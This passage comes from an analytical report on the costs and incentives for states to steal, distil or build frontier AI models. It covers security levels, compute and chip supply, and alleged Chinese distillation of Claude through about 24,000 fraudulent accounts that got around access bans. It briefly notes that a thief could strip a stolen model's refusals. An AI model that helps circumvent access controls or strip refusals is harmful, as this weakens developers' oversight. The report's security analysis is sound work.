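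Internal models may also be harder to reach because, without customers, they can run on fewer machines and fewer people need to know they exist. This protection weakens once a company depends on the model for its own work, as Anthropic did with Model 2, because more staff and systems need access to it. Carelessness can also expose internal models. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, although access to a model is not the same as a copy of its weights.

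Even moderately better protection could remove the gain. In the example, if the chance of success falls from 50% to 37.5%, theft on the first day only breaks even.

### Security levels and commitments

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
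| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Delaney and Acharya compare SL5's measures to those that protect nuclear weapons. They think SL5 would be too expensive for any single company, and that completely isolated networks could slow the company's research. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with SL2, which would not be expected to stop a determined state. For such a state, the technical part of *C* was probably small compared with the value of a frontier model.

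Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and has revised it many times. Three versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A state planning to steal weights therefore can't assume that a company's commitments will stay the same until the theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers unreleased models. It lists weight security among the barriers that limit what the company's own models can do, so the same investment may protect against both theft and a misbehaving model.

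### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all reserved the option to weaken their safeguards if other developers have weaker ones. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

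OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed a similar adjustment if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that one company's security achieves little if a thief can get the same capability elsewhere. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a state tries to steal all three, with an independent 50% chance of success at each company. It has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one. If one company cuts the thief's chance to 10%, the state's overall chance is still 77.5%. If all three do so, it falls to about 27%. If someone publishes an equally capable model, the state can download that instead.

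But a company that applies this reasoning could easily relax its security too soon. If its internal model is months ahead of any rival's, a rival's weak security does not make its weights less worth stealing. Public benchmarks can also make a rival look closer than held-out tests do. If each company treats the others' weakness as a reason to lower its own standards, all of them may end up less secure than any intended. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits this only partly, because it is easy to be slightly more protective than a careless company.

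Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leaders kept to such limits while followers continued, their lead would shrink, and so would the gain from stealing their weights. But the proposal concerns the pace of development, so companies would still need a separate agreement on protecting their weights.

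Delaney and Acharya expect companies to underinvest in security without government help, partly because work such as fixing bugs in shared software benefits competitors who did not pay for it. They also warn that good security takes a long time to build, so a company that relaxed its security while its rivals were close might still be exposed when its next internal model pulled well ahead.

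## What it takes to distil, steal, run or build a frontier model

Distilling a frontier model costs far less than building one but produces an imperfect copy. Theft yields the whole model, and two servers can be enough to run it for a small team. A state would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to offer the model to a whole country or run a large research programme on it.

### The cost of building

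Analysts measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, but marks this figure as speculative. If both figures are right, GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute. Yet the two models score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 148.2 for K2.5 and 150.0 for GPT-5.

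Spending more on compute doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 80 times as many as K2.5, and scored 147.4. Methods and data also improve with time. DeepSeek trained V3.2 in 2025 with a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and V3.2 scores 20 points higher. A state that builds a model half a year after the leader therefore doesn't have to spend as much as the leader did.

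The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of that bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that developers first use compute on small experiments, on synthetic data and on models they never release. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for the final run of V3. That would cost about $7 million at $2.50 an hour, the price of an H100 in the *TasteVal* experiments. China's developers together use about a hundred times as many hours a year on training and experiments, according to a rough estimate in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

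A thief who wants only the finished model avoids all these costs, but one who wants to build the next model must still pay for many of the experiments.

### Three ways to keep up with less compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways a developer might make up for such a gap: having better ideas, copying the leaders' ideas, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each helps only if it benefits the poorer developer more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both double their efficiency.

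A shortage of chips encourages new ideas by forcing developers to look for savings, and a failed idea costs less in a small training run than in a large one. But testing ideas takes chips too, and some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more in larger runs. Richer companies can also outbid poorer ones for staff. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, and thinks richer developers probably innovate faster.

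Ideas also leak through gossip, job changes and published papers. Working from only an outline of the design, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team's version scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Ho doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even a developer who understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead. Leaders can also copy ideas from other developers, especially those who publish their weights.

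Training on a stronger model's answers helps followers most, because the leaders have less to learn from weaker models. Ho guesses this shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. He concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though he admits his evidence is limited and a breakthrough could prove him wrong.

K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the compute, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. This is consistent with Ho's argument, which explains why such followers stay behind and is compatible with a steady lag of a few months. A state content with last autumn's model needs much less compute than one that wants to lead.

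Ho thinks the gap in ability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls hold back Chinese companies. The gap could widen, and China could take longer to match American models, if the leading companies use their extra chips to automate their own research.

### What distillation copies

DeepSeek trained Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The resulting student models show how much of a model's ability distillation preserves. Ho reports their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA.

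| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored 9 points lower than R1 on GPQA and 3 points lower on MATH. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but did only slightly better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Small students can evidently learn a well-defined skill much more easily than broad scientific knowledge. However, the scores do not show how much the students learned from R1, because the Qwen models already had some ability before distillation.

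The training data consisted of about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. At the $15 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3, that many tokens would cost $60,000. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million at the same price. Both sums are far below the $150 million that an attempted theft costs in the worked example, although the student model's developer must also pay for training.

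Ho's estimate that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold rests on a few indirect comparisons:

- With R1 as teacher, the Qwen students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score.
- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so it can't account for more than a sixfold saving in tokens.
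- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate, judging by their speed. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

One of these comparisons is in tokens and another is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. The saving also depends heavily on which test is used, as the R1 results show. A several-fold saving is a reasonable guess, but it is too imprecise for a state to plan a budget around.

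Distillation also has limits that more data won't remove. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Students may do well on benchmarks but worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling facts. To reason well in many settings, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so the follower has to build and pay for that stage itself. A student can't learn from answers the teacher refuses to give, which may be why Kimi K3 was weak at advanced hacking.

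### What a stolen copy adds

Stealing the weights gives a thief the teacher model itself, without a long training run. In the R1 example, the teacher scored 71.5% on GPQA, while the best student scored 62.1%. The thief could also remove the model's refusals and use it without the developer watching or cutting off access.

Someone with the weights could also distil better student models. Distillation in its original sense trains a student model on the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Customers usually receive only the finished text, but anyone running the model can read all the probabilities.

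A thief who steals a released model gains only its advantage over the best available model distilled from it. A nine-point lead on a science test would rarely justify a large intelligence operation, but hacking ability that the developer's filters keep from customers might, as might an unreleased model.

Weights files are large, which makes them hard to move out of a data centre unnoticed, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude that size alone is weak protection.

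### The memory for one copy

Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so Kimi K3 is a useful stand-in. The memory a model's weights take up is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes weights in a 4-bit format. At half a byte per parameter, that is 1.4 terabytes. The published file is somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because K3 keeps some layers at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, holds 1.13 terabytes, so holding the weights takes two servers, with 2.26 terabytes between them.

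A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page described running K3 on two such servers. The model produced 16.8 tokens a second for one person, or roughly 750 words a minute. With 54 simultaneous requests, it produced 147 tokens a second in total, or fewer than three per request. At the single-user speed, generating a million tokens would take 16.5 hours.

Sixteen chips at $2.50 an hour cost $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year. An H200 may cost more than that, but even several times as much would be a small expense for a state. At 147 tokens a second, each million tokens would cost about $76, five times what Moonshot charges. A state running the model privately would be paying the difference for secrecy and control. The user's set-up could have been more efficient, since total output was still rising at 54 requests and newer Nvidia chips handle K3's 4-bit format better.

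Getting the model to run took some work, even with instructions. The user first tried vLLM, a free program for running models, but a bug in its K3 version filled the chips' memory. A second program, SGLang, worked after two adjustments, using settings that its developers had published for K3. Someone who stole a closed model would have no published settings and would have to write much of this software or steal it as well. The time this takes is part of the delay *d*.

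### From one copy to a national service

At the rate of 54 requests for every 16 chips, serving a million people at once would take almost 300,000 chips. A well-designed service needs fewer. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips so that the model runs more efficiently, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide recommends several servers for customer traffic. But even Chinese companies that run their own models have struggled to meet demand. Asia Society reports that Zhipu had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous daily level after users overwhelmed its servers.

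A laboratory with the same set-up would need 16,000 chips to run a thousand automated researchers at the single-user speed. ChinaTalk estimates that China's developers need a pool of about 128,000 H100-class chips for training and experiments, so the researchers would take up an eighth of it before running any experiments. Better software would also reduce the number of chips needed to run the researchers, but their experiments would still require additional chips.

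The share *u* of a stolen model's value that a state can realise therefore depends on what the state wants the model for. A hacking unit that needs only a few dozen copies may realise nearly all of the value it wants. In the worked example with a four-month wait, a state with enough chips for everything it planned would gain $50 million on average instead of losing $50 million.

A state with few chips, such as Russia or Iran, could not offer a stolen frontier model to its whole population, but it might well find 16 chips, or several hundred, to run one for an intelligence agency. A shortage of chips is less of a barrier to this kind of use than to catching up in research.

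### How many chips China has

In 2026, ChinaTalk estimated China's AI chip count in two ways. The supply-side estimate adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled, made or rented, and expresses the total as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
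| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's estimated total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about an eighth of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk reaches the same figure from the compute that China's AI services and developers appear to use, but this agreement is limited support because it depends on an assumption about the share of chips in use. The visible work requires only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk assumes that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. If the share were a tenth, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and if it were three tenths, 1.9 million.

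Chinese factories can't quickly make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei's chips are better suited to running a stolen model than these numbers suggest. Chips have to read weights from memory for each token a model produces, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, does half as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but has memory of similar speed. Epoch calculates that it may match Nvidia's current B300 in memory speed per dollar if it costs around $20,000. Chinese developers already have experience with such chips, since DeepSeek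 V4 runs on a related Huawei chip, according to AI Central. A shortage of Nvidia chips is therefore a bigger obstacle to training a new model than to running a stolen one.

### Changing export controls

In January 2026 the US government changed its policy on chips and allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, up to half the number American customers had bought. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, put the limit at up to 850,000 chips. Sales on that scale would increase China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 baseline, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. But 850,000 chips would add only about 30% to ChinaTalk's total, so IAPS must be using a much narrower baseline.

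Almost none of the sales went through. AI Central reports that the US required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, and that by April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company had given up selling AI chips there.

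The same month, the US moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. A rule of 19 November treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese customers need a licence to rent large numbers of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up more than a third of China's supply.

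Losing access to chips in data centres abroad would affect Chinese developers more than a thief. A state that stole an American model would be unlikely to run it in another country's data centre, where the owner might notice. But SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training home, where it would use chips that could otherwise run a stolen model. The rule could therefore delay China in building an equal model and leave it fewer chips to run a stolen one.

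### Whether compute matters more than the model

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that the gap between the best Chinese and American models is the wrong thing to watch. He points out that developers use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading model. A country with fewer chips can therefore still produce very good models, but it can't make enough of them.

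He compares AI systems to virtual employees. A country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. On this view, stealing a model makes the thief's workforce more skilled but no larger. If the stolen model needs more chips per copy than the thief's own, the workforce shrinks.

Heim's figures have held up only partly. He expected China to match American models in 2025, but Epoch AI's index shows China at least four months behind all year. He put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, while ChinaTalk's numbers suggest it is closer to six to one, if the United States can use most of the chips that China can't.

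His argument is also weaker where a task is too hard for the follower's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, so running ten times as many copies might achieve nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time. At its typical cost in that test, a state that stole it could attack a thousand similar networks for about $168,000, far less than the likely cost of the theft. The number of copies may well matter more than a few months' lead in quality for raising a country's output, but for espionage and sabotage, a few copies of a better model could be more useful than many copies of a weaker one.

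### The routes compared

For a state that wants the abilities of today's best released model, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | Main cost | Delay | What the state gets | What is missing | If the public lag shortens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Hundreds of millions of dollars, plus experiments and staff | Months for an established developer, longer for a newcomer | Its own model and the skill to make the next | Whatever the leader has achieved since | Building a single model pays off less, but the skill keeps its value |
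| Download | Chips to run the model | About four to six months on broad benchmarks | A full copy for private use | The leader's newest abilities | Becomes more attractive |
| Distil | Perhaps $60,000 to $1.5 million for answers, plus training | At least one training run after the teacher's release | A weaker imitation | Some broad knowledge, and anything the teacher refuses to answer | Offers less that is not already free |
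| Steal | The operation, retaliation, and chips to run the model | Time to get in and set up the copy | The full model, possibly before its release | Know-how, serving software and later versions | Released models lose much of their value, while unreleased ones keep their extra months |
| Buy access | $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 | None after release | Answers | Secrecy, control and a guaranteed supply | Matters less to states that can run open models |

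## What states and companies have been seen to do

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of any model's weights as of December 2025, and no government or developer has publicly reported a theft by a state since. Reports of easier ways to catch up are much more common. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale, and an American jury has convicted an engineer of stealing Google's secrets about AI hardware.

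Weights have leaked without a break-in. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its first Llama model and began sharing it with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. They lost most of their value within five months, because Meta let anyone download the stronger Llama 2 in July 2023. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a compressed copy of one of the company's older models.

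### The breaches at Fireworks AI

The incident closest to weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, three days later, Fireworks reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Later that month intruders broke into an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines.

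On 9 November Fireworks said in an updated notice that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The secrets were passwords and keys that give access to other systems. 杨 describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers.

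*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that works for money, rather than on a state. The weights were unfinished and came from customers of Fireworks, a hosting company, not from a frontier developer. Some of the unfinished files may have been customised versions of models that anyone can download, since Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models.

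Fireworks linked its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Reselling access makes sense for criminals because the victim pays for the chips. A criminal who stole the weights would have to pay for the chips, which fits Banerjee's doubt that anyone could make money by serving a stolen model. But a state that wants to use a model in secret has other reasons to steal it.

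The case also shows that a victim can take a long time to learn what it has lost. If the first breach did reach the unfinished models, Fireworks needed about a month and an outside security firm to find that out, even though the intruders were ordinary criminals.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

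| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got it through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people active on their own platforms.

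DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges with Claude, but their number is a poor measure of what a developer learned. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which let it use Claude as the judge in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. A few examples of this kind may be more useful for training than many routine ones.

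Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start copying a model almost as soon as it is released, and most of the remaining delay is the time needed to train on the model's answers.

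### The advisory of September 2026

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in addition to the companies Anthropic named. According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. They also say DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

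The agencies think the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". But a government can know about a practice without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results, so the advisory is stronger evidence about the companies than about the Chinese state.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek did the distillation for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the original version could have been distilled only from older models on the list, such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during the year, and later versions could have been distilled from some of the newer American models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI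 gives away. These problems do not refute the main charge, but they make the lists a poor guide to which models were used to train any particular one.

NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. A count of the company's exchanges may therefore include ordinary paid use as well as distillation.

The three Chinese AI labs that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Neither fact shows whether the accusations are true.

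Toner (2026) told the US Senate that distillation is "not inherently nefarious", noting that Google makes its Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones and that academics commonly distil models from the major companies. The objection to the Chinese developers is that they distilled models without permission, through accounts that hid who they were, and to compete with the companies whose models they used.

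### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models is much stronger than the evidence of how much they gain from it. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development. Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree".

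K3 became the test case because it brought Moonshot so close to the frontier. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for K3. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. If both accusations are true, it is even harder to tell how much of K3's quality came from distillation, because better chips would have helped too.

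Lambert's first reason for doubting the charge is K3's quality. He thinks a company could not get this close to OpenAI and Anthropic mainly by copying them. This reason is weak on its own, because people who think distillation is important would expect it to produce good models. Lambert himself notes that a student model can outperform its teacher.

Lambert's technical evidence is better. Moonshot changed how K3 relates distant parts of a text to each other and how information passes between its layers. K3 also contains 896 "experts", separate parts of the network, of which it uses only 16 at a time. Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability. Lambert traces one of the changes to academic work published in late 2024. A developer does not get an improvement like this by collecting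 Claude's answers. But the figure of 2.5 is Moonshot's own, and the "better data" could include data distilled from American models, so part of the gain may still come from them.

Lambert also offers explanations for how a company with far less money could keep up. Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their chips for training, and catching up is cheaper than inventing the next kind of model. He has heard that they have meaningful training compute because they get around export controls. These explanations don't require much distillation, but they don't rule it out.

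Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, which limits how much Fable 5 can have contributed. Five weeks is enough time to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, but hardly enough to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on them. Those last stages still matter for reasoning and agent work, the skills Anthropic saw Moonshot target. Earlier models on the agencies' list, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had also been available for much longer.

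K3's weakness at advanced hacking could mean that it learned from models whose filters block such questions, or that Moonshot had not yet worked on hacking. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in Britain's tests of simulated network attacks. Unless Moonshot found a way round the filters, it must have taught its model much of this skill by other means.

The reported billions of tokens are about the size of the data set DeepSeek used to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and a tiny fraction of the trillions used to pretrain a frontier model. That is large enough to make a real difference to particular skills, but it does not show that distillation is central to any model's abilities.

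Only the Chinese companies could measure how much distillation helps them, by training the same model once with answers from American models and once without. They have little reason to publish the result. Based on the available evidence, distillation probably saves them money and some time, mostly in programming and agent work. The public evidence is too weak to support the agencies' use of the word "core".

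### If American companies cut off access

The dispute matters for theft because stopping distillation could lengthen China's wait and so make the weights more attractive to steal.

The American government is trying to stop distillation. According to CNAS (2026), a White House memorandum of 23 April described industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China, and previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold those responsible accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In September, the agencies recommended that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the responses less useful for training.

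In the worked example, a state with a four-month wait loses $50 million on average if it attempts a theft. The table shows what happens if that state loses the benefit of distillation and has to wait longer.

| Time that distillation had been saving | New wait | Net value of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4.5 months | −$25 million |
| One month | 5 months | 0 |
| Two months | 6 months | +$50 million |
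| Four months | 8 months | +$150 million |

Cutting off access would barely change the incentive to steal weights if Lambert is right that distillation contributes little, but if the agencies are right, it could make theft worthwhile when it wasn't before. People who think Chinese models depend heavily on distillation therefore have the most reason to worry about weight security once distillation stops. Because security takes a long time to build, developers would have to strengthen it before distillation was cut off.

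Cutting off access completely would be difficult. Anthropic's ban on sales to China did not keep the three companies out, and Martindale points out that a developer can buy records of conversations from third parties without contacting the American company. A partial block would make distillation more expensive, but it would lengthen the wait by less than the table's last rows suggest.

Russia would also wait longer, because its developers rely on Chinese open-weight models. In July Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source and global diffusion, as Interconnects recounts, but how much this helps Russia depends on how capable a model Chinese companies can build.

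### Trade secrets

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of information about its hardware and the software that runs it. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. They described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He also founded an AI company in China while still working at Google.

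Economic espionage means stealing a secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The conviction does not mean that the Chinese government sent Ding, and someone planning to start a company has commercial reasons to take such documents anyway.

Later cases also concern material other than model weights. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential material about its Grok models before starting a job at OpenAI. In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three engineers in California with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, including material on phone processor security, and with moving some of it to Iran. Both the lawsuit and the indictment are accusations, and the xAI case involves two American companies and no foreign state.

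Ding's choice of documents fits the cost-benefit argument. Chinese models trail American ones by months, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. Stolen chip knowledge could in principle save a Chinese company more time than a stolen model, and it would keep its value when the next open-weight model came out.

But Ding may have taken what he did because he had access to it. He worked on the software for Google's AI supercomputers, so documents about them were part of his job, whereas few employees have reason to handle a frontier model's weights. Prosecutors are also more likely to catch an employee who copies files to a personal account than to catch a foreign intelligence service. We can therefore learn a good deal about insiders from convictions, but little about what states most want to have.

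### Do followers prefer the cheaper routes?

One can read this record as support for Banerjee's argument. Followers had a strong interest in American models and the companies' defences were imperfect, yet the cases that became public involved distillation and the theft of know-how. On this reading, somebody should have stolen weights by now if doing so were worth the trouble.

A successful theft of model weights might leave no public record. Distillation takes place on the developer's own service and produces millions of log entries, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that has stolen a model has no reason to announce it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model. If a theft would have had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of any public report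 should lower that estimate to 17%. If the chance was only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

The lower chance seems closer to the truth for a capable state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with recent security reviews, who told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. That level is meant to stop criminal groups but not capable states. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had written in its August risk report that state attackers who exploit a chain of previously unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

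Because security was weak, a state that badly wanted a model could probably have taken one. If none did, the likely reason is that it wasn't worth it, which supports the argument that followers prefer cheaper routes. But with weak security, the company might not have noticed a theft, and this removes much of the evidence that followers have kept to those routes.

Distillation and weight theft would also attract different groups. The six companies in the advisory want training data for commercial products, most of which they publish. If a company published a stolen model, the original developer might recognise it, and the company could face lawsuits and sanctions. An intelligence service has no product to launch and might want a model for hacking. Filters on the public service withhold help with hacking, so that is the ability distillation is worst at copying. MiniMax's decision to distil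 Claude is therefore not evidence that China's intelligence services would do the same.

States and companies may work together. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that distilled abilities could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) describes a claim that this is already happening. If so, the state gets some of what it wants from the companies' work and has less need to steal a released model, though it would still have to steal an unreleased one.

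Nearly everyone who has described this record has an interest in how others read it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. It argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that Chinese progress therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. The American agencies want companies to cooperate with them against China. Lambert used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, argues against heavy restrictions on them, and was impressed by Moonshot's staff when he visited. These interests don't make their evidence false, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that the accused could contest it in detail, but only the companies can see the logs.

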